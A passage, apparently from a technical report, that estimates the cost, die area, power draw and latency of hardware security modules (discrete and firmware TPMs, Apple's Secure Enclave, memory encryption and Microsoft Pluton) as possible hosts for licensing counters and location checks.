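Large PC makers probably pay less than any of these prices. They order millions of chips and can buy directly from the manufacturer or get competing bids. Laptops also don't need the wider temperature range. Contract prices are not public, but Mouser sells a simpler Infineon authentication chip for 72 cents in quantities of 8,000, so $1 to $1.50 is a reasonable guess for a TPM in very large orders.

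At $2.34, the TPM chip would cost about 0.4 per cent of the price of a $600 laptop. It costs 23 times as much as a ten-cent microcontroller, and even at $1 it would cost ten times as much. It is also more than 900 times as expensive as the 10,000-gate block at 180 nm. The TPM does far more than that block, but much of the difference in cost comes from its separate processor, memory and package, and from the margins of the companies that make and sell it.

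### Board space and power

The SLB9672 measures 5 by 5 millimetres and is at most 0.6 millimetres high. Infineon's example circuit adds four small capacitors, which together might cost 2 to 5 cents to buy and mount. All of this fits easily on a laptop's circuit board, but a cheap microcontroller in a common eight-pin package occupies only about 30 mm², so adding the TPM would nearly double the area of the chips. The TPM also needs four wires for communication and one for reset. An eight-pin microcontroller has at most six pins left after power and ground, and the TPM could take five of them.

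The chip draws at most 35 milliamps while working and typically 120 microamps while asleep. At 3.3 volts, that is 116 milliwatts and 0.4 milliwatts. It goes to sleep after 50 milliseconds without a command, so it is asleep nearly all the time. If it signed one quote an hour and each took half a second, the quotes would use about 1.5 joules a day and sleep would use about 34 joules.

A 50 watt-hour laptop battery could power the sleeping TPM for 14 years, but a typical 225 milliamp-hour coin cell would last only 78 days. In theory, the same cell could last more than 12 years in a sensor that draws 2 microamps while asleep. The designer could cut power to the TPM between uses, but this would need a switch, and the TPM would have to start up and collect its measurements again each time. For a battery-powered sensor, the standby current may therefore be a bigger obstacle than the price.

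### Certification

Buyers of security chips often want an independent evaluation as well. Common Criteria is an international standard for such evaluations, with seven assurance levels. At the fourth, EAL4, a laboratory examines the design, tests the product and reviews how the manufacturer develops it. An EAL4+ evaluation includes some requirements beyond that level.

Manufacturers have to repeat some of this work as the product changes. Infineon's security target, the document that defines what the laboratory evaluates, went through six revisions between July 2021 and August 2025. Several added firmware versions, and the last reduced the certificate's scope to the firmware update process. The FW16 version has a separate security target, Infineon's *OPTIGA Trusted Platform Module SLB9672_2.0 v16 SLB9673_2.0 v26 Security Target* (2026), which had reached version 2.7 by February 2026.

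These documents do not give the cost of certification, and manufacturers rarely disclose it. For a chip of this kind, $200,000 to $1 million for the first evaluation is a plausible range, including the laboratory's fees and the manufacturer's own preparation. Suppose the first evaluation costs $500,000 and each of six revisions costs $100,000, for a total of $1.1 million:

| Chips sold | Certification cost per chip |
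|---|---|
| 1 million | $1.10 |
| 10 million | 11 cents |
| 100 million | 1.1 cents |
| 1 billion | 0.11 cents |

Every figure in the table is proportional to the assumed total, so each would double if certification cost twice as much. Even then, certification would add only about a fifth of a cent to each chip if a billion were sold. At a million units, it would add nearly half the chip's distributor price. Small device makers therefore have good reason to buy a certified chip and share the certification cost with Infineon's other customers. If regulators required certification at this level, a company that added its own security block to a low-volume microcontroller would have to pay the full amount.

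### What a firmware TPM borrows

A firmware TPM avoids most of the cost of a separate chip by running on hardware the device already has. *fTPM* (Raj, Saroiu and colleagues, 2015) describes the version that Microsoft developed for Windows phones and tablets with Arm processors, which reached millions of devices. Phone makers had little space, money or power to spare for a separate TPM chip.

Microsoft's design relies on TrustZone, a feature of many Arm processors that lets them switch between a "normal world" for the operating system and a "secure world" for protected code. An extra signal on the memory bus marks each access as secure or non-secure, and the hardware blocks non-secure accesses to protected memory. Chip designers had already included TrustZone for other purposes, so the TPM did not add to TrustZone's cost.

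TrustZone has no storage of its own, so the TPM keeps its data in the device's ordinary flash memory. Many flash packages include a small replay-protected area, which accepts a write only if it carries a valid authentication code and the current value of a counter. This prevents other software from replacing the TPM's data with an old copy. The TPM encrypts the data before storing it to keep it secret.

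Borrowed storage is briefly unavailable during start-up, after the firmware has unloaded its storage drivers and before the operating system has loaded its own. If the device restarts in that period, Microsoft's TPM cannot check whether someone has been guessing passwords, so it rejects some requests for several minutes. A licensing counter kept in the same flash would be inaccessible then too.

Microsoft also required two pieces of hardware that TrustZone does not guarantee, a source of random bits and a fuse that holds a secret number unique to the device and can be read only from the secure world. If these took up as much area as 5,000 gates, they would cost about 0.025 cents at 40 nm. The random source also has to be fast enough. Raj and colleagues calculate that a TPM needing 500 random bits would take 25 seconds to get them at start-up if the source produced only 20 bits a second. The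 TPM 2.0 specification later allowed devices to save unused random bits for the next start-up.

The largest hidden cost may be memory. The 2015 design reserved 32 megabytes of main memory for the secure world, worth about 16 cents at an illustrative $5 per gigabyte. That is over 600 times the estimated cost of the fuse and random source, but the TPM accounted for only part of that memory because the secure world also ran other services. Device makers buy memory in fixed sizes, so the reservation mostly reduces the memory available to other programs rather than adding to the bill of materials.

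Firmware TPMs are also available for embedded products. wolfSSL's *Hardware vs Firmware TPM* advertises one that needs no change to the circuit board, provided the processor has a protected area to run it in. A ten-cent microcontroller usually lacks such an area and may have only a few kilobytes of working memory, so it has almost none of the resources a firmware TPM would use.

### Which kind is faster

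Raj and colleagues compared four mobile devices that had firmware TPMs with three machines that had discrete TPM 2.0 chips, running each command ten times. The mobile devices had Arm processors with clock speeds from 1.2 to 2.2 GHz. For most commands, even the slowest firmware TPM was faster than the fastest discrete chip. It was 2.4 times as fast for decryption and about 15 times as fast for sealing, which encrypts data so that only that TPM can recover it. The firmware TPMs were faster because phone processors are much faster than the small processors in discrete TPMs.

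Creating a key for RSA, an older public-key scheme, was an exception. The TPM has to find two large prime numbers, and the time this takes depends heavily on luck. The slowest firmware TPM averaged 11.6 seconds and the fastest discrete chip averaged 4.5. Three of that chip's ten attempts took 0.3 seconds, probably because it had found some primes in advance. The SLB9672 also prepares up to seven RSA keys while idle. Elliptic-curve keys don't require a search for primes, so a licensing scheme that used them would not have this delay.

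The 2015 tests did not time quotes. In a 2017 discussion among Linux developers (Bottomley 2017, *tpm2-space*), one figure for a quote was 810 milliseconds, and Greg Wettstein reported an average of 600 milliseconds on an Intel Kaby Lake computer. The developers did not specify whether these TPMs were discrete or firmware.

Newer timings come from papers on different subjects. *Teaching an Old Dog New Tricks* (2024) uses TPMs to verify computations on encrypted data, *Building Trust in Data for IoT Systems* (2024) attests Raspberry Pi computers, *Proof of Cloud* (2025) checks where cloud software is running, and *TPM-Attest* (2026) proposes a way to detect cheating in Linux games.

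| Source | Hardware | Operation | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Teaching an Old Dog New Tricks* | discrete TPM | one signature | 196 ms |
| *Building Trust in Data for IoT Systems* | Raspberry Pi 4 with a TPM | quote | 361 ms |
| *Proof of Cloud* | server with a hardware TPM | quote | about 550 ms |
| *TPM-Attest* | Intel firmware TPM | quote | 2,100 ms |

The firmware TPM is the slowest in this group, but the comparison is unfair because *TPM-Attest* timed a whole command-line program, which may do more than request the signature. Intel's firmware TPM also runs on a small management processor, so it doesn't benefit from the speed of the main cores. The advantage Microsoft found in 2015 therefore applies to firmware on fast phone processors, but may not apply to firmware TPMs in general.

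Most of the SLB9672's delay comes from work inside the chip rather than communication with the main processor. Its connection carries about 33 million bits a second, so even the longest command it accepts, 2,000 bytes, takes only half a millisecond to send. A faster signature engine could therefore reduce the delay much more than a faster connection would.

A quote can also account for only a small part of the time attestation takes. *TPM-Attest* tested a desktop computer with a log of about 8,000 measurements, a realistic number after a few hours of use. Reading and processing the log took 12.2 of the 15 seconds needed for the first attestation. When the software kept its earlier results and processed only the new entries, attestation took about 3 seconds.

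One 2.1-second quote a day takes 0.002 per cent of the day, and the main processor can do other work while the TPM produces it. Bottomley argued in 2017 that software should use the TPM only for operations that need a secret key, and gave the example of a private network service that would need about one such operation an hour.

Location checks are much more sensitive to delay. At 150 km per millisecond, a 550-millisecond quote would add 82,500 km to the possible distance, more than twice the circumference of the Earth. Subtracting the average signing time would still leave a large error if the time varied as much as in the *TPM-Attest* measurements, where the standard deviation was 110 milliseconds, or 16,500 km. A TPM could be useful for location checks only if the timed reply did not have to wait for the TPM's signature.

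### The AMD stutter

In early 2022, owners of some PCs with AMD's Ryzen processors reported that their computers briefly froze. Applications stopped responding, sound crackled and the mouse cursor stuttered, according to HotHardware's *Bugs In AMD Ryzen fTPM Are Reportedly Causing Stuttering Issues*. A forum post, *AMD fTPM Causes Random Stuttering Issue*, put the typical freeze at one to two seconds, three or four times a day. Users found that the freezes stopped when they turned off the firmware TPM.

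AMD confirmed the problem in March, as BetaNews' *AMD confirms system stutter problem for Windows 10 and Windows 11* (2022) reported. The firmware TPM sometimes carried out long operations in the flash chip on the motherboard that also holds the computer's start-up firmware, and some computers could stop responding until these operations finished. Using the same chip for both saved AMD the cost of separate storage but could delay the rest of the computer.

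If the forum post's figures are right, affected users lost at most 8 seconds a day, or 0.03 per cent of eight hours' use. The freezes were still bad enough for people to turn off a security feature, even though an average that small would look acceptable in a specification. For devices that people use directly, the longest pause can matter more than the average slowdown.

Both workarounds had drawbacks. Turning off the firmware TPM could stop a computer that used Windows disk encryption from starting, according to HotHardware's *AMD BIOS Updates Arrive To Resolve Ryzen TPM Stuttering Issue In Windows*. Owners could instead buy a plug-in module with a discrete TPM, but Tom's Hardware's *AMD Issues Fix and Workaround for Ryzen's fTPM Stuttering Issues* reported prices of $20 to $170 for a module whose main chip costs a few dollars. Adding security hardware to a computer after it is sold can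 therefore cost far more than including it at the factory.

AMD sent corrected firmware to motherboard makers, who then had to release it to their customers. In February 2023, AMD engineer Limonciello (2023) wrote in *Avoid triggering an fTPM bug from kernel* that not many system designers had distributed the fix. By then the problem had become more common on Linux because version 6.1 of its kernel had begun using the firmware TPM as a source of random numbers by default. Limonciello's patch stopped Linux from doing this on computers with the faulty firmware.

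Reports of stuttering continued, so Linux developers stopped using the random number generator in every AMD firmware TPM, including those with the supposed fix. Limonciello, in *tpm*, wrote that Linux did not need the TPM's generator on processors with their own instruction for generating random numbers. The change caused some Intel computers to crash when they went to sleep, which required another patch, according to Phoronix's *Linux Fix Incoming For Intel Fallout*.

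This work took up engineers' time at several companies for more than a year, but an estimate of silicon area includes none of it. A licensing counter could cause similar pauses if it shared flash memory with the rest of the computer. Saving the count once a minute would mean 1,440 writes a day, so designers would need to save it less often, keep the writes from blocking other work, or give the counter its own memory.

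## Apple's Secure Enclave

Apple builds a small separate computer, the Secure Enclave, into the same die as the main processor, whereas a discrete TPM needs its own chip and a firmware TPM runs on the main processor. According to The Eclectic Light Company's *A brief history of the Secure Enclave*, the enclave first appeared in 2013 in the iPhone 5s, whose A7 chip used it for fingerprint recognition. It now also protects payment keys and disk encryption. The enclave has most of the parts that governance silicon would need, so its size roughly indicates what a full set would add to a phone or laptop processor.

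### The parts and the kind of cost each adds

Apple describes the parts in *The Secure Enclave*, a chapter of its security guide, but does not publish the area of the enclave or any of its parts. The last column of this table is therefore inferred from what each part does.

| Part | Function | Kind of cost |
|---|---|---|
| Processor core | runs only the enclave's software, at a low clock speed | die area |
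| Boot ROM | holds unchangeable start-up code | a little die area |
| Boot Monitor | hashes code before the core may run it | a little die area, mostly design effort |
| Random number generator | supplies random bits for new keys | a little die area |
| Root keys | hold a secret unique to the device, in fuses | a little die area and a factory step |
| AES engine | encrypts with keys that software cannot read | die area |
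| Public-key engine | signs and encrypts with RSA or elliptic curves | die area |
| Memory protection engine | encrypts and checks the enclave's part of main memory | die area and some main memory |
| Power and clock monitors | stop the enclave outside safe operating limits | a little die area |
| Secure Storage Component | keeps secrets and counters without power | an extra chip |
| Operating system | manages keys and requests | design effort |

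In newer chips, Apple's enclave also shares hardware with the rest of the phone. Face recognition needs a neural engine, a processor for machine learning. The enclave had its own in the A11 to A13 chips, but from the A14 onwards it takes turns using the phone's main one. A small controller clears the engine's state at each switch. This avoids duplicate circuitry but makes the design more complicated.

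Some of the security work takes up no space on the chip. Since the A13, Apple has used mathematical proofs to check the public-key engine's encryption. It also seeks certification under FIPS 140-3, a US standard for cryptographic modules, for each major operating system release, according to Apple's *Secure Enclave Processor security certifications*.

### A separate chip for counters

The enclave's fuses are its only built-in storage that keeps data without power. In older devices, Apple paired the enclave with an EEPROM, a simple rewritable memory chip. Starting with the A12 phone chip and the S4 watch chip, Apple replaced the EEPROM with the Secure Storage Component, which has its own boot code, random number generator, secret key, cryptography engines and tamper detection.

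Devices released since autumn 2020 have a second version of the Secure Storage Component, with "counter lockboxes" that limit the number of passcode guesses. Each lockbox stores two 128-bit values, an 8-bit count and an 8-bit maximum, 34 bytes in all. The component adds one to the count before it checks a passcode. It resets the count to zero if the passcode is correct, and erases the lockbox if the count exceeds the maximum.

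A licensing counter could work similarly, with a signed licence replacing the passcode. Eight bits allow 255 steps. If a licence lasted 30 days, each step would cover 2.8 hours of use, so the chip would write to the counter only eight or nine times a day.

Apple doesn't publish what it pays for the component, but 30 to 60 cents seems plausible at its volumes. As a rough comparison, Mouser sells a simpler Infineon authentication chip for 72 cents. A plain EEPROM might cost 5 cents. Apple doesn't say why it uses a separate chip, but the reason may be that foundries generally don't offer flash memory on their most advanced processes.

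### What die photographs show

An early attempt to identify the enclave in a photograph of the A7 chip was mistaken. In September 2013 the analysis firm Chipworks suggested that a block of memory, which it estimated at 3 megabytes, could be the enclave, according to MacRumors' *A Closer Look at Apple's A7 Chip from the iPhone 5s* (2013). Chipworks called its labels "best guesses".

AnandTech's *An Update on Apple's A7* reports a speed test from the following month, which timed one processor core as it read data sets of increasing size. Between 1 and 4 megabytes, reads were faster than main memory would allow, so the block had to be a cache that the main processor could use. AnandTech's *Chipworks Disassembles Apple's A8 SoC* later described it as a 4-megabyte cache for the processor and graphics. At roughly 0.12 square micrometres per bit on the A7's 28 nm process, 4 megabytes takes up at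 least 4 mm², or 4 per cent of the 102 mm² die reported in AnandTech's *Chipworks Provides First Apple A7 Die Shot* (2013). Mistaking the block for the enclave would therefore have greatly overstated the chip area used for security.

Later public photographs haven't settled the matter. Angstronomics' *Apple A16 Die Analysis* identifies the caches, processor cores, graphics and neural engine but not the enclave. Paid reports may contain better measurements. TechInsights' *Apple M1 APL1102 Processor TSMC N5 FinFET Process Digital Floorplan Analysis* includes a table of block sizes for Apple's first Mac processor, and Yole Group sells a similar analysis. But TechInsights' description mentions only "major functional blocks", and the enclave may be too small to count as one.

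### Bounds on the area

Without a measurement of the Secure Enclave's area, we have to estimate it from the likely number of transistors. The A19 Pro, Apple's leading phone chip of 2025, has a die area of 98.6 mm² (Ganti 2025, *Apple A19 Pro die shot showcases smaller profile chip*). Its 2026 successor, the A20 Pro, is about the same size, according to a pre-launch leak reported by Notebookcheck, so the percentages should still hold.

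The lower bound is based on an enclave with 200,000 gates, enough for a small 32-bit core and compact versions of the engines, and 32 kilobytes of memory on the die. The upper bound is based on 5 million gates and 1 megabyte of memory on the die. More than that seems unlikely, because the enclave runs its software from a reserved part of main memory. Each gate has four transistors, and each bit of fast on-chip memory has six.

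The older A15 has 15 billion transistors in 107.7 mm², according to SemiAnalysis' *Apple A15 Die Shot and Annotation*, or 139 million per square millimetre on a 5 nm process. The A19 Pro's 3 nm process is denser, so the lower bound on area assumes 200 million per square millimetre, while the upper bound uses the A15's figure. If a 3 nm wafer costs $20,000 and 80 per cent of its area ends up in working chips, each usable square millimetre costs about 35 cents.

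| Step | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| Transistors in logic | 0.8 million | 20 million |
| Transistors in memory | 1.6 million | 50 million |
| Transistors per mm² | 200 million | 139 million |
| Area | 0.012 mm² | 0.5 mm² |
| Share of the A19 Pro die | 0.012% | 0.5% |
| Cost of the silicon | 0.4 cents | 18 cents |

The upper bound is 40 times the lower, and both depend on assumed gate counts, which measurements of open designs such as OpenTitan could help check. Apple's enclave is probably nearer the upper bound, since it runs a complete operating system and serves many applications. Even so, it would take up at most about half a per cent of the die, and the storage chip beside it may well cost more than the enclave.

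On an older 180 nm process, the lean version's 200,000 gates alone would take up 2.7 mm², too much for a 1 mm² microcontroller, and cost about 5 cents. At 40 nm, they would take up 0.21 mm² and cost about a cent.

### The T2, a whole extra processor

Intel's processors had no Secure Enclave, so from late 2017 Apple added one to many Intel Macs on a second chip, the T2. According to teardown measurements published by SemiWiki, the T2's die is 104 mm², including a 17.4 mm² four-core processor copied from the A10 phone chip. TSMC made the die, which is larger than the A19 Pro's, on a 16 nm process. It shares its package with 1 gigabyte of memory.

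At an illustrative $5,000 per wafer, with 80 per cent of the area in working chips, the die would cost about $9. The memory, at $5 per gigabyte, would add $5. The total would be $14 before packaging and testing, nearly 80 times the upper bound on the cost of an enclave in the A19 Pro.

Security accounts for only part of this. The T2 also controlled the solid-state drive, which had previously needed its own chip, and handled video processing and housekeeping tasks. In one test cited by SemiWiki, a Mac with a T2 encoded video in half the time of a Mac with the same main processor but no T2.

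The oversized processor may also have made financial sense. SemiWiki suggests that Apple weighed the cost of a redesign against that of the extra silicon, and the T2 sold in much smaller numbers than a phone chip, so fewer units would have shared the redesign cost. On the same assumptions, the four cores cost about $1.50 per chip, or $15 million over ten million chips. That is half of Leef's minimum for designing even a low-complexity system on a chip. Once Apple began making its own Mac processors in 2020, it put the enclave and the drive controller on the main die and no longer needed the second chip.

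### The enclave in a watch

An enclave can fit in a small battery-powered device such as an Apple Watch. In Apple's feature table, the S6 and later watch chips have the same memory protection, storage component and AES protection as the A14 phone chip, and lack only the Boot Monitor.

Apple doesn't publish the enclave's power draw, but the Apple Watch's battery sets an upper limit on it. A 300 milliamp-hour battery at 3.85 volts that lasts 18 hours supplies 64 milliwatts on average. The screen, radios, sensors and main processor use most of that, so the enclave must average far less.

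A watch can support an enclave more easily than a cheap sensor can, because it is recharged every day or so and has main memory that the enclave can use. A sensor that draws 2 microamps from a 3-volt cell while asleep uses about one ten-thousandth of the watch's average power, so the enclave's use in a watch doesn't show that it would suit such a sensor.

### How an integrity tree protects memory

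The enclave's software and data sit in ordinary memory chips outside the processor. The memory protection engine encrypts each block and stores an authentication tag with it, a short code computed with a secret key. If anyone alters the block, the tag no longer matches. An old block would still match its old tag, so since the A11 and S4 chips the engine has also included in each tag a value that changes with every write. The engine has to protect these values too, and storing them all on the die would take too much space.

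An integrity tree solves the problem by protecting groups of values with a smaller set of values, and repeating this until the last set fits on the chip. Apple doesn't publish the dimensions of its tree, but Intel did for a similar engine in its 2015 PC processors. Gueron (2016), in *A Memory Encryption Engine Suitable for General Purpose Processors*, describes how it protects 96 megabytes of data in 64-byte blocks:

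1. Each block has a 56-bit counter and a 56-bit tag. The counters take up 12 megabytes and the tags another 12.
2. Eight counters fit in one block, and a single counter on the next level protects that block. This level needs 1.5 megabytes.
3. The next two levels shrink by the same factor of eight, to 192 and then 24 kilobytes.
4. The top level needs 3 kilobytes and stays on the processor die, where outside hardware can't change it.

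The engine has to fetch six blocks from memory to read one block and check it fully. A small cache of recently checked counters can reduce the number of fetches, because the engine can stop as soon as it reaches a counter in the cache. At best it fetches only the data and its tag.

Gueron measured the slowdown with a program that plays Go, using ten input files. It ranged from 2.2 to 14 per cent and averaged 5.5 per cent. It varied because some inputs made the program access main memory much more often than others did.

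The tree also uses memory. About a quarter of Intel's protected region holds counters, tags and gaps instead of data. The same share of a 16-gigabyte laptop's memory would be 4 gigabytes, worth $20 at $5 per gigabyte. The tree would also need to be taller. With two more levels, 16 gigabytes of data would need 8 kilobytes on the die, but a full check would fetch eight blocks instead of six. *SecScale* (2024), a proposal for protecting server memory, identifies this growing depth as a source of delay.

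Newer trees pack more counters into each block but can still be slow. *SecDDR* (2022) proposes protecting the connection to the memory chips instead. In simulations, a system with this design ran 18.8 per cent faster on average than one with a 64-way tree, and 37.7 per cent faster on memory-heavy programs, though the two designs don't give identical protection.

Apple avoids most of this cost by using the tree only for the enclave's memory. Apple says the engine protects that memory without performance trade-offs, but it publishes no measurements. Apps on the main processor don't use the engine, so it adds no delay to their memory accesses.

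### Encrypting all of memory

Server processors from AMD and Intel can encrypt all of their memory, without an integrity tree. They can also run confidential virtual machines (AMD's SEV-SNP and Intel's TDX), which are simulated computers whose memory the cloud company operating the server cannot read.

Three sets of tests show how much the slowdown depends on what a program does. The internet company Cloudflare tested plain memory encryption on an AMD server in *Securing Memory at EPYC Scale* (2020). Misono, Stavrakakis and colleagues compared confidential virtual machines with ordinary ones on AMD and Intel processors in *Confidential VMs Explained* (2025). *Two-Way Confidential VMs (2cVM)* (2026) includes a test of programs that mostly calculate and seldom exchange data with other devices.

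| Source | Protection | Work | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloudflare | AMD, encryption only | memory bandwidth | 3.7% |
| Cloudflare | AMD, encryption only | average of 11 results | 0.7% |
| Misono and colleagues | AMD SEV-SNP | memory tests | 7.3% |
| Misono and colleagues | Intel TDX | memory tests | 4.1% |
| Misono and colleagues | SEV-SNP and TDX | BERT, a language model | up to 18% |
| *Two-Way Confidential VMs (2cVM)* | AMD SEV-SNP | mostly calculation | 0.8% |

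Memory encryption accounts for only part of the BERT result. A virtual processor that runs out of work normally hands control back to the software that manages the server, and this handover can take up to 6.8 times as long with TDX. Misono and colleagues reduced the slowdown by letting idle virtual processors wait in a loop, which uses more processor time. Network performance fell further, by up to 60 per cent in a demanding test, because network hardware cannot write directly to protected memory and the processor has to copy the data.

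*Query Cost Model Calibration in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) finds that the overhead of SEV-SNP also varies in databases, depending on how a query moves data, so a single percentage for the processor can be misleading.

The delay to each memory access is more relevant for a laptop or phone that doesn't run virtual machines. *TME-Box* (2024) reports this delay for an Intel server processor that encrypts memory and checks a tag on every block. The encryption engine added at most 6.8 nanoseconds to a read from main memory and nothing to a read from the processor's caches. If an ordinary read from main memory takes 100 nanoseconds, the delay is at most about 7 per cent, and it affects only the minority of reads that go to main memory.

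A licensing counter and its keys don't need any of this, because they fit in a few hundred bytes on the die or in a storage chip. Encrypting all memory would cost much more. At 35 cents per square millimetre, the A19 Pro's die costs about $35, so losing 4 per cent of its performance would be equivalent to losing $1.40, nearly eight times the upper bound on the cost of the whole enclave.

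## Microsoft Pluton

Microsoft Pluton is a security processor that Microsoft designed and that AMD, Intel and Qualcomm build into their PC processors. Like Apple's Secure Enclave, it is a small separate computer on the main die, but its firmware and the surrounding chip come from different companies. Microsoft (2020) announced it for PCs after using the technology in Xbox consoles and Azure Sphere, a platform for internet-connected microcontrollers. Pluton can serve as a computer's TPM, so researchers can time it against discrete and firmware TPMs.

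Every Pluton has its own processor core, start-up code in read-only memory (ROM), working memory, random number generator and engines for hashing, AES and public-key cryptography (Sakib, *Understanding the Microsoft Pluton security processor*, 2025). At start-up the core runs the ROM code, which checks the firmware's signature and loads the firmware into the working memory. Because that memory is on the die, Pluton doesn't need the integrity tree that protects the Apple enclave's share of main memory. But all of the firmware has to fit in on-die memory, which takes up more area than logic does.

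Pluton's firmware is stored in the motherboard's flash chip, and Windows can replace it during start-up with a newer version from Windows Update. Microsoft can therefore fix mistakes directly, whereas AMD had to rely on motherboard makers to distribute its fix for the stuttering caused by its firmware TPM.

Pluton cannot control or intercept code on the main processor cores, according to Sakib. Like a discrete TPM, it could therefore check a licence but not measure the main processor's work.

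### Which processors have it

Microsoft listed these PC processors in early 2026. The last column draws on Sakib's description of how each company provides the hardware.

| Maker | Processors with Pluton | Hardware that runs it |
|---|---|---|
| AMD | Ryzen 6000, 7000, 8000, 9000 and Ryzen AI | a dedicated security processor |
| Intel | Core Ultra 200V, Core Ultra Series 3 and Core Series 3 | Intel Partner Security Engine |
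| Qualcomm | Snapdragon 8cx Gen 3 and Snapdragon X | Qualcomm's Secure Processing Unit |

The amount of extra silicon probably differs between Qualcomm, Intel and AMD. On Qualcomm's Snapdragon X chips, Pluton runs as a set of protected apps on the company's own security processor, so it may need hardly any new circuitry. Intel expanded the management engine it had put in its processors for years, according to heise online's *Microsoft security controller Pluton is also coming to Intel Core*. AMD's version is closest to a complete additional block.

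A computer with Pluton doesn't necessarily use it as its TPM. PC makers can choose another TPM and leave Pluton to do other security work. In July 2026, Microsoft added a notice that it would phase out Pluton's TPM function on AMD and Qualcomm computers, according to *Hello Again* (2026), a paper on Windows sign-in. Those computers will instead use the chipmaker's own firmware TPM or a discrete one. The Pluton hardware will remain, and Microsoft has planned other uses for it, including a key store for Windows programs that works even when Pluton is not the TPM.

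### Area, price and certification

None of the four companies seems to have published Pluton's chip area or how much it adds to a processor's price. The most detailed public description of AMD's hardware is Microsoft's *Pluton Security Processor ROM* (2024), a certification document for the Ryzen 6000 series. It identifies the core as an Arm Cortex-R4, a 32-bit design for embedded systems, but does not give the size of the memory.

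A generous guess is that Pluton has a million gates and 1 megabyte of working memory. On a 7 nm process, close to the one AMD used for the Ryzen 6000, this would take up about 0.4 mm². If a wafer costs $10,000 and 80 per cent of its area ends up in working chips, the block would cost about 7 cents. Most of that is for the memory, so a version with 256 kilobytes would cost less than 3 cents.

AMD put Pluton in every Ryzen 6000 processor. Buyers who never use it therefore pay for it too, but AMD avoids the much larger expense of designing a second die without it.

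Pluton's certification took more than two years. Microsoft submitted its draft under the US standard FIPS 140-3 in May 2022 and was still revising it in November 2024. Sakib reported in January 2025 that Pluton had recently received the certificate. By then AMD was already selling a newer design, the Ryzen AI 300 series.

The certificate covers only the ROM and the hardware it uses, which mainly check signatures on firmware. Each firmware application would need a separate validation. Microsoft can repair a chip after sale by updating its firmware, but requiring certified firmware could make every significant update slower and more expensive. AMD fixes the ROM's contents in the chip's layout before manufacturing, so correcting a mistake there would mean making new chips.

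### How Pluton compares with other TPMs

The broadest published timings are in *TPMScan* (Svenda, Dufka and colleagues, 2024), which covers 78 TPM firmware versions from six vendors: AMD, Infineon, Intel, Microsoft, Nuvoton and STMicroelectronics. Only 45 of those versions have timing results, because the team didn't add timing tests until 2022. The test program ran each operation 1,000 times with the same input and timed it with the host computer's clock. Many measurements came from volunteers' computers, where other programs could interfere, but the team found no unexplained differences between machines with the same TPM.

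Firmware TPMs were generally the fastest, followed by the integrated TPMs that used Pluton, which matched or beat discrete chips. Firmware TPMs were also faster than discrete ones in Microsoft's 2015 comparison. The full set of tests took tens of minutes on a typical firmware TPM and up to ten hours on a discrete one. *Teaching an Old Dog New Tricks* reports similar signing times for discrete and integrated TPMs but doesn't name Pluton.

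The speeds of firmware and discrete TPMs overlap, however. For one type of anonymous signature, an older Intel firmware TPM took about 102 milliseconds, while a discrete chip from Nuvoton took about 66 and another from STMicroelectronics about 215. Among Intel's firmware TPMs, the version in Comet Lake processors took almost ten times as long to produce an ordinary elliptic-curve signature as the one in Jasper Lake processors.

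### Two processors, two sets of firmware

Svenda and colleagues tested two AMD processors that they identified as using Pluton for the TPM. The TPM firmware was labelled as AMD's on the Ryzen 9 7950X, a 2022 desktop processor, and as Microsoft's on the Ryzen 7 PRO 7840U, a 2023 laptop processor. The table gives median times.

| Operation | AMD firmware | Microsoft firmware |
|---|---|---|
| AES encryption or decryption | 210 ms | 26 ms |
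| Signature with a 1,024-bit RSA key | 207 ms | 51 ms |
| Creating a 2,048-bit RSA key | 414 ms | 2,129 ms |

AMD's firmware took about 135 milliseconds to return random numbers, its fastest operation. AMD's earlier firmware TPMs took less than 3 milliseconds. Moving the TPM to dedicated hardware therefore seems to have made this operation at least 45 times slower.

Microsoft's firmware was roughly ten times as fast as AMD's for most operations, but it took five times as long to create a 2,048-bit RSA key. The two took almost the same time to sign with a key of that length. Faster hardware alone would not produce this pattern, because it should speed up every operation.

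AMD's firmware also slowed down slightly each time it created a symmetric or elliptic-curve key. After 1,000 keys, each new one took about 14 milliseconds longer than at the start. Microsoft's firmware did not slow down, so this too seems to come from the firmware.

Svenda and colleagues could measure only what went in and out of the TPM, so their explanations are inferences. The keys had the same statistical properties as those from AMD's earlier firmware TPMs, so they think AMD adapted that code and ran it on the slower Pluton core. Data transfers between that core and the main processor may have added to the delay. They also suspect, but could not confirm, that AMD's firmware created RSA keys outside Pluton, perhaps on a faster part of the chip, which would explain why that operation was so quick.

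The desktop processor's TPM may not have run on Pluton. Microsoft describes Pluton's software as its own, but this TPM's listed maker was AMD, and a PC can contain Pluton while using a different TPM. If the TPM ran on AMD's older security processor, its times are not measurements of Pluton, and the comparison is weaker evidence of how firmware affects speed on the same hardware. The laptop results are safer to use because the laptop TPM's version name included both "MSFT" and "Pluton".

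Either set of times would be acceptable for a daily licence check but too long for a location check that doesn't correct for the delay. Even a 135-millisecond delay would add about 20,000 km to the estimated distance, which is half the Earth's circumference.

These results may not apply to current PCs. The newest firmware in the study dates from mid-2023, and as of August 2026 the project's page listed no later measurements. Nobody seems to have published comparable timings for newer Pluton processors. Microsoft has since rebuilt the firmware around Tock, an open-source operating system written in Rust, starting with AMD's Ryzen AI and Intel's Core Ultra 200V processors in 2024. A change that large could alter the timings even on the same hardware.

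### Pluton in a microcontroller

Azure Sphere is a better guide to Pluton's cost in a smaller device. Microsoft's first experiment, Project Sopris, modified MediaTek's MT7687, a Wi-Fi microcontroller for smart-home products. Microsoft recognised that security would be too expensive for many products if it took up too much die area, according to eeNews Europe's *Microsoft Project Sopris securing low cost internet connected devices*. But Microsoft's paper on the prototype did not give the added cost, according to Hwang's *Sopris*.

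The MT7687 already had cryptography engines and a random number generator. Pluton replaced them, so the net addition was smaller than the whole Pluton block. CNX Software's *Microsoft is Working with Mediatek on Project Sopris Secure WiFi MCU* reports that the engineers also added more memory and a memory management unit, which keeps programs out of each other's memory.

The commercial product was MediaTek's MT3620. Its Pluton block has a 200 MHz Arm Cortex-M4 core, 128 kilobytes of working memory, start-up ROM, 4,096 fuse bits and the usual cryptography engines, according to Stiles's *The Hardware Security Platform Behind Azure Sphere*. The rest of the chip is large for a microcontroller, with a 500 MHz processor that runs a version of Linux, two more Cortex-M4 cores for time-critical work, a Wi-Fi radio with its own core, and 4 megabytes of main memory.

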